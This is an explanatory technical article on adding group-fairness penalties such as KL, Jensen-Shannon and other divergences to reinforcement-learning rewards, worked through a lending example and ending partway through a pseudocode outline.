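# Fairness penalties in reward functions: trading accuracy against differences between groups' decisions

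## What is a fairness penalty in a reward function?

A fairness penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from the training objective of a decision-making system. The penalty grows as the system's decisions differ more between groups of people, which are defined by a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age. The penalty weight, usually written λ, sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a given reduction in the difference between groups. The idea comes from classification, where designers add the penalty to the loss that a program minimises. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from scores for its own decisions, called rewards, designers can subtract the penalty from the reward.

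### A lender that learns from rewards

The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent tries actions and collects rewards, without being told which action is right. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each decision for each case. After each round of decisions, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the decisions that brought higher rewards. The agent must occasionally try a decision that looks second-best, because otherwise it can't learn what reward that decision would bring.

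Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and 60% of group 0 would repay a loan, compared with 30% of group 1. The lender reads each application and approves or rejects it. It earns a reward of 1 for approving someone who would repay or rejecting someone who would not, and 0 for a mistake, so its average reward is its accuracy. A lender with perfect foresight would score 1, and one that rejected everybody would score 0.55, because 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 would default.

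Real lenders mind some mistakes more than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a reward that is r₊ for accepting a qualified person, −r₋ for accepting an unqualified one and 0 for a rejection. If an applicant would repay with probability p, approval has a positive expected reward only when p exceeds r₋/(r₊ + r₋), so a lender that loses more from defaults should be more cautious. The 1-or-0 reward is cruder, with a threshold of one half, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

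The example also treats each application as a separate problem, so its one-step reward leaves out any effect a decision has on later applications. Reuel and Ma distinguish bandit problems, in which the agent's choice has no effect on the situation it meets next, from Markov decision processes, in which it does. Real lending is closer to the second, because borrowers may respond to a bank's decisions by, for instance, closing credit cards, which changes their credit scores. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with hiring. A firm may do well this year by recruiting only from familiar parts of the applicant pool. Recruiting more broadly lowers its results at first, while it learns about other applicants, but may bring it stronger applicants later.

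### Three meanings of equal treatment

Hiding the sensitive attribute from the lender is not enough, because other information gives it away. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, report an example that used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. In the data, the share of men with high incomes exceeded the share of women by 0.19. A simple classifier widened the gap to 0.34 in its predictions, and the gap was still 0.28 when the researchers removed sex from the inputs. An address can stand in for race in the same way. Agents that learn from rewards face the same problem because, as *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, both the inputs and the rewards often carry implicit information about the attribute.

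So the designer has to look at the decisions and choose what about them should be equal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes three conditions that recur throughout the literature. Demographic parity requires that every group receive each decision at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate only among qualified applicants, here the people who would repay (the true-positive rate). Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who would not repay.

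The perfectly accurate lender approves exactly the people who would repay. Its record looks like this:

| Condition | Quantity compared | Group 0 | Group 1 | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 60% | 30% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approvals among repayers | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Approvals among repayers; among non-repayers | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0% | Yes |

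Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity forbids the ideal predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, which can make decisions much less accurate. They think that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". They also object that demographic parity allows careless selection. Suppose the lender approves exactly the 60% of group 0 who would repay and then picks 60% of group 1 at random. The approval rates match, but every repayer in group 0 gets a loan while four in ten repayers in group 1 do not, and six in ten of group 1's non-repayers receive loans on which they will default. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) describe how a firm could hire under-qualified women to meet a quota, and someone could later cite their performance as a reason to hire more men.

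These are good objections, but they depend on the label "would repay". Kamishima and colleagues describe banks that refused minority applicants without assessing them, or rejected people they should have approved. The first kind of bank has few records of minority borrowers, and the second has incorrect records. A lender whose decisions match such records perfectly will satisfy equalized odds as measured against them, but will repeat the old treatment. Demographic parity does not depend on the label. This is also convenient in practice because, as Cimpean and colleagues note, an employer learns how good an applicant was only if it hired that applicant.

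No calculation on the table above will resolve this, because one has to know why 60% and 30% differ. Hardt and colleagues prove that any test using only the joint statistics of decision, outcome and attribute, as all three conditions do, will fail to distinguish some situations that call for different intuitive judgements of fairness.

### The penalised objective

Once the designer has chosen a condition, the penalty follows. For demographic parity the objective is

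$$J(\pi) = \text{Acc}(\pi) - \lambda \, D(P_0, P_1).$$

Here π is the policy and Acc(π) is its expected accuracy. P₀ and P₁ are the decision distributions, meaning the shares of approvals and rejections in each group, and D is a divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The formula is therefore expected accuracy minus λ times the divergence between the two groups' decisions. It also covers lenders with more than two options, such as approve, reject and refer to a human, because *Causal contextual bandits with one-shot data integration* defines demographic parity as requiring the same distribution over actions whatever the sensitive attribute.

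Designers can choose from several measures for D. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) writes it for classifiers as the divergence between one group's predictions and the other's. The absolute gap between approval rates is simpler and is enough for a first calculation. The perfect lender has a gap of 0.3, so it loses 0.15 and scores 0.85 when λ = 0.5, and it scores 1 when λ = 0 because there is no penalty. Above λ = 1.5, the perfect lender scores lower than one that rejects everybody, although other policies score higher than both.

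Under equal opportunity, the designer compares approvals only among repayers, so the perfect lender incurs no penalty however large λ is. The conflict between accuracy and fairness in this example therefore comes from choosing demographic parity. A lender with imperfect information can also face a conflict under the other conditions, because its errors may affect one group more than another.

A penalty lowers the reward when decisions differ between groups. Some difference can remain after training if removing it would lower the reward for accuracy by more than it would lower the λ-weighted penalty. A constraint instead forbids differences above a limit. Deng and colleagues use a constraint in their model of a lender, which maximises its total reward over a sequence of steps. At every step, the groups' approval rates (or the rates among qualified applicants) must stay within a tolerance of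 each other, and this tolerance shrinks as learning goes on.

Published systems depart from the textbook formula in ways that affect how to interpret their results. *FRAMM* (Theodorou, Glass and colleagues, 2024) selects hospitals and clinicians for medical trials with a reward of the form U + λF, where U measures enrolment and F is the entropy, or evenness, of the racial mix among the enrolled patients. F rewards diversity but does not measure differences in how often members of each group are enrolled. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) adds a weighted correction to the original reward. The system learns this correction, which depends on the group. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the penalty in the objective of PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. This penalty is based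 on the rewards that agents with and without the attribute have received and expect to receive. Other designers adjust the advantage, an estimate of how much better a decision was than the policy's average in that situation. Penalty weights from different systems are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why put the penalty in the reward?

The usual technical reason is that accuracy has no useful gradient. Supervised learning, in which a program fits labelled examples, normally adjusts a network by following the gradient of a smooth error measure. A count of correct decisions isn't smooth, because it stays the same when the network changes slightly and jumps when a decision flips. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, point out that a reward need not be differentiable, so the designer can shape it for the task. They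 treated COVID-19 screening as a series of rewarded guesses and gave larger rewards for correct guesses about patients from groups that were rare in the data.

Theodorou and colleagues needed this freedom more. Their program has to choose a handful of sites from a list of ten or twenty, and the fairness term depends on the combined patients of all the chosen sites. They sample rankings of the sites, score each ranking and make high-scoring ones more probable. This requires the gradient of the ranking probabilities but not of the reward.

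This argument is weaker than it sounds for the one-step lender with complete records. The lender could get a gradient the way Kamishima and colleagues do, by computing the penalty from predicted probabilities, which change smoothly. The reward has a clearer advantage when outcomes come late, as when a borrower repays over years or a new employee proves good or bad after months on the job. Cimpean and colleagues include this in their formal model, where the feedback signal may be partial, sparse or delayed. Even with delayed rewards, though, the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

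Including fairness in the reward is also convenient because standard algorithms maximise a single total, so the designer can often leave the algorithm unchanged. Theodorou and colleagues preferred this to minimum quotas for each racial group, which they expected to limit total enrolment when the number of sites is fixed. But someone has to decide before training how much weight to give fairness relative to performance. Cimpean and colleagues regard this as the main defect of earlier work, since the people responsible for a decision can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for a given gain in fairness. They instead keep performance and fairness as separate rewards, learn policies that balance them differently and let the stakeholders choose afterwards.

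### From classifiers to language models

Kamishima and colleagues supplied an early version of the formula in 2012. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, by minimising

$$-L + \eta R + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

where L measures how well the model fits the data, R is the fairness penalty and η its weight. (Their λ does a different job: it discourages large coefficients Θ and so prevents overfitting.) The penalty R estimates the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. KL thus entered fairness penalties before anyone had written a theory of fairness for reinforcement learning. The supervised line is still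 active: *MIFair* (2026) generalises the 2012 penalty and keeps the weight η.

Reuel and Ma date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning to a 2017 conference paper by Jabbari and colleagues, who required that an algorithm never favour one action over another unless the favoured action has a higher long-term reward. They proved that an algorithm that obeys this rule throughout its learning can need a number of steps exponential in the number of possible situations before it performs well. Their work included no penalty and no comparison of group rates. Fairness terms entered reward functions through applications. The systems that Reuel and Ma survey include one from 2019 in which agents earn less when their share of a common resource strays from the average, and a 2020 recommender whose reward combines the user's response with the gain in fairness. Reuel and Ma found the field's definitions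 "highly inconsistent", with some mutually exclusive, and listed the training of language models on human feedback as a neglected area.

Since the survey, *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025) has stayed close to the original approach, combining accuracy, fairness and a preference for few input variables in one reward. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) takes up the neglected area and imposes fairness constraints on the reward model, the component that scores a language model's answers during training. It also uses a KL term, but to measure how far the trained model drifts from a reference model rather than the distance between two groups. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the training reward unchanged and adds a separately trained fairness score, multiplied by λ, to the finished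 policy's own scores when it makes a decision, so an operator can change the weight without retraining the policy.

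## What does KL divergence between groups measure, and how do the alternatives differ?

KL divergence turns the perfect lender's approval rates, 60% for group 0 and 30% for group 1, into a different number from the absolute gap of 0.30. For every possible decision d, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' rates, and then averages these logarithms using the rates of group 0 as weights:

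$$D_{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=\sum_d P_0(d)\,\ln\frac{P_0(d)}{P_1(d)}.$$

For the lender this comes to

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx 0.416-0.224=0.192.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A single term can be negative, as the one for rejections is here, but the total is never negative.

KL divergence measures how much the lender's decisions reveal about the applicants' group. An observer who sees a run of decisions, all about members of one group, can use them to guess which group it is, since approvals are evidence for group 0 and rejections for group 1. With a divergence of 0.192 nats, if the applicants belong to group 0, each decision raises the log odds of group 0 by 0.192 on average, so ten decisions typically bring an observer from even odds to about 7 to 1. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max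 F-divergence Regularization*, mention this link to an observer's error rate as one attraction of such penalties.

If we swap the groups, the sum becomes 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.184. The result changes because the average now runs over group 1's decisions. Demographic parity gives no reason to put either group first, so the choice is arbitrary unless the penalty includes both directions. Zhong and Tandon sum over all ordered pairs of groups, which would give 0.376 for this lender.

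### Infinite penalties and two repairs

The direction matters much more when one group never receives a decision that the other does. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group 0 and nobody in group 1. The approval ratio is 0.6 divided by zero, so the KL divergence from group 0 to group 1 is infinite. In the other direction, approvals have zero weight and the divergence is 0.916. For this reason, Kamishima and colleagues used the Hellinger distance instead of KL to measure how far a classifier's output departs from its training data. A network that outputs probabilities seldom produces an exact zero, but counts of actual decisions are often zero, especially in a small group.

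The usual fix, called smoothing, is to add a small constant to each group's count of every kind of decision. Suppose the lender approves 120 of 200 applicants from group 0 and none of 20 from group 1. Adding one approval and one rejection to each group brings the KL divergence down to about 1.20, while adding a tenth of each gives about 2.51. Either value works for training, but the size of the penalty now depends on an arbitrary constant in just those cases where the lender excludes a group altogether.

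The Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no such constant. It compares each group with the midpoint M = ½(P₀ + P₁):

$$JS(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M).$$

The midpoint includes every decision that either group receives, so no denominator is zero. The result is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. For the original lender it is 0.046, and for the lender that approves nobody in group 1 it is 0.274. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) omits the two factors of one half, which doubles every value, so a designer who borrows a penalty weight has to check which version it was chosen for.

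### What a small KL guarantees

Most people who set a fairness target will state it as a gap in approval rates, and Pinsker's inequality connects this gap to KL:

$$|a_0-a_1|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)},$$

where a₀ and a₁ are the two approval rates. For the lender the right-hand side is √0.096, or 0.310, against a true gap of 0.30. (The reverse direction gives 0.303.) A designer who wants to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points can do so by pushing KL down to 0.005.

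A small gap, however, does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do rates of 51% and 50%, but the KL divergence is about 0.0039 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second, roughly a twentyfold difference. This is defensible, because one point doubles an applicant's chances when approvals are rare but hardly changes them near 50%. Designers should still know that a KL penalty weights the same gap more heavily when approvals are rare than when they are near 50%.

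For a small gap δ between two groups' approval rates around a common rate p, KL divergence is approximately δ²/(2p(1−p)). Halving the gap therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the incentive to close the rest weakens as the gap shrinks. An absolute-gap penalty provides the same incentive until the gap is zero, so the two penalties can lead to different final policies and different losses of accuracy.

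### Mutual information and the prejudice remover

With several groups the designer must combine several comparisons. One way is to compare each group with the pooled distribution P̄, which holds the decision rates among all applicants together, and to weight each group by its share w of the applicants:

$$I(\text{decision};\text{group})=\sum_g w_g\,D_{KL}(P_g\,\|\,\bar P).$$

This equals the mutual information between decision and group, which is the average of the logarithm of P(g,d)/(P(g)P(d)) over all applicants. Since P(g,d) = w_g P_g(d) and P(g) = w_g, the shares cancel inside the logarithm and leave the KL terms above. With two equally large groups, the pooled distribution is the midpoint, so mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.046 for our lender.

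The shares do not cancel outside the logarithm, so mutual information can be small when one group is small, even if the groups' approval rates are far apart. With 200 applicants in group 0, only 20 in group 1, and approval rates still at 60% and 30%, mutual information falls from 0.046 to 0.015. It falls because the pooled rate is now close to group 0's rate, and group 1, whose rate is much further from the pooled rate, gets only one eleventh of the weight. A designer whose main concern is a small minority should weight the groups equally or compare them directly.

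Kamishima and colleagues' 2012 penalty, the prejudice remover, estimates this quantity within the loss. They average the predicted probabilities within each group and over the whole dataset and use these averages as the group and pooled distributions. Their earlier shortcut of feeding each group's average features into the classifier had given poor approximations.

Comparing groups' average probabilities can miss differences in their decisions. Suppose a classifier gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.6, but gives half of another group 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 accepts everyone in the first group and only half of the second. A policy that samples its decisions from its probabilities does not have this problem.

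The test used 16,281 census records, with high or low income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0.851 and the gap in predicted high incomes was 0.189. With a weight of 15, accuracy was 0.801 and the gap was 0.050. With a weight of 30, accuracy was 0.769 and the gap was 0.010. Only about 24% of the people in the data had high incomes, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored about 0.76, and at a weight of 30 the classifier had lost most of its advantage over such a program.

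An older method by Calders and Verwer, which adjusts a simpler classifier directly until the gap is close to zero, had an accuracy of 0.813 with a gap of −0.002. Kamishima and colleagues concede that this method removes prejudice more efficiently, but argue that it raises the scores of everybody in the disadvantaged group equally, whereas their penalty takes account of which features depend on the group. They illustrated this with 20,000 artificial cases. Two features carried the same useful signal, but the second was shifted up by 1 for one group and down by 1 for the other. The unpenalised classifier gave both features the same weight, so the shift affected its scores. With a penalty weight of 150, the classifier gave the features weights of opposite sign that nearly cancelled, while its group-specific constants offset the shift. By our calculation from the published coefficients, the score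 is about 2.3 times the signal minus 0.6 in one group, and 2.0 times the signal minus 0.5 in the other. Above a penalty weight of 200, the results became unstable because training can get stuck in the objective's many local minima.

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, still includes the prejudice remover, with a default weight of 1. In the census test, a weight of 5 reduced the gap only from 0.189 to 0.143, so the default is unlikely to reduce the gap much. *MIFair* extends the penalty to more than two classes and to combined groups, such as the eight formed by sex, race and relationship status. For equalized odds, it adds the mutual information among people with a positive outcome to that among people with a negative one.

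### Absolute gaps, entropy and cross-entropy

With only two possible decisions, the absolute gap in approval rates equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each decision. KL divergence depends on the same two approval rates but uses a different formula to measure how far apart they are. With more than two possible outputs, groups can have the same average but different distributions. For example, a bank might offer everyone in one group a loan at 6%, and offer half of another group 3% and the rest 9%. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) notes that most earlier work measures departures from demographic parity as a difference or ratio of averages, and proposes distances between entire distributions instead.

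The entropy term that Theodorou and colleagues used for medical trials rewards an even mix of groups among the people selected. If the groups are the same size, an even mix is equivalent to equal approval rates. With 200 applicants in one group and 20 in the other, equal approval rates produce a ten-to-one mix with an entropy of 0.305. To reach the maximum of 0.693, a lender would have to approve the small group at ten times the rate of the large one. A medical trial may need an even mix to include enough patients from a small group to learn anything about them, but few people would want a bank to lend on that basis.

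Cross-entropy looks more like KL, and is easy to mistake for it:

$$H(P_0,P_1)=-\sum_d P_0(d)\ln P_1(d)=D_{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)+H(P_0).$$

Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus H(P₀), the entropy of group 0's decisions. If the designer subtracts cross-entropy from the reward, the agent gains by making the groups' decisions alike, but it also gains by making nearly the same decision about everyone, because the policy controls both distributions. When cross-entropy is used as an ordinary classification loss, P₀ is the fixed distribution of true labels, so H(P₀) is constant and doesn't affect training.

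| Approval rates, group 0 and group 1 | Absolute gap | KL, 0 to 1 | KL, 1 to 0 | Jensen-Shannon | Cross-entropy, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.046 | 0.865 |
| 60%, 0% | 0.60 | infinite | 0.916 | 0.274 | infinite |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 95%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.215 |

A cross-entropy penalty can be higher for equal treatment than for unequal treatment, as the last two rows show. The penalty is 0.693 for a lender that approves exactly half of each group, but only 0.215 for one that approves 95% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. This matters in practice because researchers have used a cross-entropy penalty in choosing treatments for hypertension.

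### The f-divergence family

KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon all belong to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(P,Q)=\sum_d Q(d)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}\right),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL, and −ln t gives KL with the groups reversed. Choosing ½|t−1| gives total variation, (t−1)² gives the χ² divergence, and (√t−1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance. For our lender, χ² is 0.429 and squared Hellinger is 0.093, so the same penalty weight buys very different amounts of fairness under different choices of f.

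In 2023, two groups of researchers turned this family of divergences into a general method for supervised classifiers, with the penalty in the loss. KL was difficult to use this way because it contains the logarithm of an average over people, which is not an average of values computed separately for each person. Neural networks train on small batches of data, and computing the penalty separately on each batch gives gradients that are wrong on average, so training may not converge.

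Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, get around this by rewriting f as a maximum. For KL the identity is

$$t\ln t=\max_A\,\left[A\,t-e^{A-1}\right],$$

and the maximum occurs at A = 1 + ln t. Inside the brackets the ratio t appears without a logarithm, so for fixed A the whole penalty becomes a plain sum over people, and a batch gives the right gradient on average. The algorithm keeps one number A for each combination of decision and group. It alternates between raising the bracketed expression by changing the A's and lowering the total loss by changing the classifier. The researchers prove that this converges to a stationary point (where the gradient is close to zero) even with batches of one person. The proof assumes that each group has members and that no decision's overall probability ever reaches zero, which is the old problem of infinite KL in another form.

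In their tests on census data, Baharlouei and colleagues found little difference between the divergences with only two groups. Differences appeared with four groups, formed by race and sex, and batches of eight people. In that setting, KL was the only method that improved accuracy and fairness together, which it did at small penalty weights. But no divergence was best throughout, and the researchers recommend choosing one by cross-validation, which means testing each on held-out data. Their finding about batch size is more robust. Their method kept its performance with batches as small as two, while rival methods got much worse. They also developed two versions for populations that differ from the training data, trained them on data from California or Texas, and tested them across 50 states. One version kept the gap between groups closer to its target, and the other was more accurate.

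Zhong and Tandon penalise the divergence between the groups' output distributions directly, so setting f(t) = t ln t gives the standard KL penalty. They use the same kind of maximum, but train a second small neural network alongside the classifier to find it. A network can represent only some functions, so its estimate is a lower bound on the true divergence, and a weak network will make the classifier look fairer than it is. *MIFair* instead counts decisions and groups within each batch, partly to avoid this underestimation.

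To compare methods, Zhong and Tandon plot the accuracy achievable at each level of inequality and measure the area under the curve. Over the whole curve their gains are slight, for instance 0.85 against 0.84 for the best rivals on census data under demographic parity. Below the inequality level of an unpenalised classifier, the result on the same data is 0.88 against 0.78. This region is the one that matters, because the penalty is meant to make decisions fairer than that classifier's. However, the comparison favours their method because it uses the best of three divergences for each dataset. Within the restricted region, χ² gave the best result for demographic parity on every dataset, while KL was best only once, for equalized odds on artificial data.

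The most recent successor, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, leaves the f-divergence family. It uses a symmetric measure based on the angle between two distributions:

$$D_{CS}=-\ln\frac{\left(\sum_d P_0(d)P_1(d)\right)^2}{\sum_d P_0(d)^2\,\sum_d P_1(d)^2}.$$

The paper proposing the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty proves that, for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the KL divergence in either direction, and takes this as a reason to expect better results. It is hard to see why a smaller number should be an advantage when λ can be raised to compensate. The result also does not hold for yes-or-no decisions. For our lender, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 0.354, nearly twice the KL divergence.

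The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. On census data with sex as the sensitive attribute, the mutual-information penalty cut the gap in positive predictions from 16.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and Cauchy-Schwarz cut it to 2.4. But the mutual-information penalty widened the gap in true-positive rates from 8.4 to 12.5 points, while Cauchy-Schwarz reduced that gap by more than 70% and lost less accuracy. The results table omits KL between the two groups, so the experiments do not show how it would have performed.

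All of these penalties are easiest to use when the groups are discrete. *Fair Policy Learning* (Liu, 2021) proposes a measure of dependence based on kernels (functions that score how similar two cases are), which also handles continuous attributes such as age and several attributes at once. The paper applies this measure to sepsis treatment policies learned from records of doctors' decisions.

### Small groups look unequal by chance

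So far the approval rates have been exact. In practice the designer estimates them from a limited number of decisions, and KL can't be negative, so chance differences never average out to zero. Suppose both groups have the same true approval rate p, and the lender has decided on n₀ and n₁ applicants. The difference δ between the observed rates is zero on average, with variance p(1−p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). Putting this into the approximation δ²/(2p(1−p)) gives

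$$E[\hat D_{KL}]\approx\frac{p(1-p)\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)}{2p(1-p)}=\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right).$$

The approval rate cancels. With groups of 200 and 20, a perfectly equal lender will show a KL of about 0.0275 nats on average. Near a 50% approval rate, a real gap of about 12 percentage points would produce the same figure. (Strictly speaking the average is infinite, because there is always some chance that the small group receives no approvals at all. The formula describes smoothed estimates, and works badly when approvals are rare.)

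The smaller group accounts for nearly all of this bias, so collecting more data on the majority hardly helps. Estimating KL from batches increases the bias. A batch of 64 people with six from the small group has an expected KL of roughly 0.09 even when the groups' true rates are equal, about half the KL for the lender with rates of 60% and 30%. This is why *MIFair* calls for large batches that include every subgroup, which is hard to do when some subgroups are hundreds of times smaller than others, as in one of its image datasets. The method of Baharlouei and colleagues corrects the gradient of a batch relative to the full dataset, but it cannot correct the bias that arises when the full dataset has only 20 people from a group.

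Other measures also average above zero when the groups are treated equally. With the same groups of 200 and 20, the absolute gap would average about 9 percentage points if both had a true approval rate of 50%. Mutual information has a much smaller bias than KL divergence, about 0.0023 nats, but its value for the unequal lender is smaller in about the same proportion. A designer can compute the value expected under equality and compare the observed penalty with it before concluding that a policy is unfair.

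### The other KL in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already had a use for KL that has nothing to do with groups. Many algorithms penalise the divergence between a new policy and an old or reference policy, so that training does not change behaviour too fast or too far:

$$E_x\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right].$$

This term compares two policies' decisions on the same applicant x and averages over applicants, whereas the fairness penalty compares one policy's decisions about two groups of applicants. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* studies a reference penalty for supervised learning, which penalizes a learned distribution for differing from a fixed one, and covers much the same list of divergences. Readers therefore can't tell from a divergence's name which of the two comparisons it is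 being used for.

The two terms can also conflict. If the reference policy approves 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, an identical new policy has a reference penalty of zero and a fairness penalty of 0.192. Moving both groups to 45% removes the fairness penalty but adds at least 0.048 nats per applicant of divergence from the reference. A designer who uses both terms has to set two weights, and a large weight on the reference penalty will preserve some of the inequality in an unequal reference policy.

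## How does a penalty on whole groups become a reward for one decision?

The lender receives a reward after each decision about one applicant, but the KL divergence of 0.192 describes its decisions about all applicants. We can't tell whether approving one person from group 1 is equal treatment without knowing how often the lender approves other people. Standard reinforcement learning can't use such a quantity directly, because it assumes that the objective is a sum of rewards. Many algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) points out that this equation fails for more general objectives, and a divergence between group rates is one of them.

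Designers can turn a group penalty into a reward for one decision in several ways. Some give the policy a much clearer signal than others about which decisions to change, and some require the lender to know every applicant's group for as long as it operates.

### One penalty for the whole batch

The simplest method is to let the lender decide on a batch of N applicants, calculate the divergence D̂ within the batch and subtract λD̂ from every reward. This may do nothing at all. Most algorithms that adjust a policy directly compare each reward with a baseline, so that the policy shifts towards decisions that did better than usual. If the baseline is the average reward r̄ in the same batch, then for applicant i

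$$(r_i-\lambda\hat D)-(\bar r-\lambda\hat D)=r_i-\bar r.$$

The penalty cancels exactly, so changing λ does not affect training. Many implementations of PPO standardise the advantages within each batch, which also cancels the penalty for a one-step lender.

With a baseline from earlier batches, the penalty still has an effect, but a weak one. The algorithm averages its updates over the N decisions, so the expected update includes only 1/N of the divergence's gradient, and the penalty's effective weight is λ/N.

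The signal is also noisy. Suppose a batch has 100 applicants from each group and the lender approves one more person from group 1, raising that group's rate from 30% to 31%. D̂ falls by about 0.014, and all 200 decisions in the batch get equal credit. Chance differences between batches move D̂ by about 0.09, roughly six times as much. Multiplying λ by 200 restores the average strength of the signal but amplifies the noise by the same factor.

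Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window instead of separate batches. After every decision, their agent receives the negative of the absolute gap between groups over its most recent decisions. A decision stays in a window of length w for w steps and shifts the gap by roughly 1/w each time, so its total effect doesn't shrink as the window grows. But the agent has to connect the decision with rewards spread over w steps. Cimpean and colleagues warn that a long window puts less emphasis on recent decisions, while a short one doesn't guarantee fairness over a longer period.

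### A separate reward for each decision

A better approach is to work out how much each decision changes the divergence. Write p for group 0's rate of decision a and q for group 1's rate of the same decision. Differentiating the sum of p ln(p/q) over the possible decisions gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial p}=\ln\frac{p}{q}+1,\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial q}=-\frac{p}{q}.$$

These are derivatives with respect to the groups' rates, and one more step converts them into rewards. If the lender approves an extra 1% of all applicants and they all belong to group 0, that group's approval rate rises by 1% divided by the group's share of the applicants. Each derivative therefore has to be divided by P(group). The "+1" is the same for approvals and rejections, so it can't affect the choice between them and we can drop it. On top of its reward for accuracy, each decision then receives

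$$-\lambda\,\frac{\ln(p/q)}{P(\text{group }0)}\ \text{ in group 0},\qquad +\lambda\,\frac{p/q}{P(\text{group }1)}\ \text{ in group 1}.$$

For the lender that approves 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, with equally large groups, the amounts are:

| Decision | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −1.386λ | +4.000λ |
| Reject | +1.119λ | +1.143λ |
| Approve rather than reject | −2.506λ | +2.857λ |

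Approving someone rather than rejecting them adds 2.857λ to the reward if they are in group 1 and subtracts 2.506λ if they are in group 0. A lender that knows only each applicant's probability of repaying would normally approve anyone above 0.5. If λ = 0.1, these adjustments mean it should lower its cut-off to about 0.36 for group 1 and raise it to about 0.63 for group 0.

This calculation is a special case of a general result, which *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) derives from the chain rule. For any smooth function F of the policy's distribution over situations and decisions, the gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient with the derivative of F in place of the reward. The paper calls this derivative a "pseudoreward". Its main difficulty is estimating the distribution when there are a huge number of possible situations,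 and it trains a separate model to do this. The lender's problem is far easier because its penalty depends only on two approval rates and the groups' shares.

A derivative is accurate only near the current rates, so the program must keep recalculating it. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a lender that knows who will repay treats the amounts in the table as fixed. If it approves a defaulter in group 1, it loses 1 point of accuracy but gains 1.43 in fairness reward. Approving a repayer in group 0 adds 1 point of accuracy but lowers the fairness reward by 1.25. The lender would learn to approve everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which is much more unequal than its starting point.

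If the lender re-estimates the rates after each small update, the incentive shrinks as the rates converge. It keeps approving 60% of group 0 and settles at about 37% of group 1, where approving one more defaulter lowers the accuracy term as much as it raises the fairness term. If the rates were equal, p/q would be 1 for every decision and the fairness term would favour neither choice.

In outline, the training program does the following:

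```
start with count[g][a] = 0 for every group g and decision a
repeat until training ends:
    decide on a batch of applicants with the current policy
    count = 0.9 * count + counts from this batch
    share[g]   = applicants in group g / all applicants
    rate[g][a] = smoothed rate of decision a in group g
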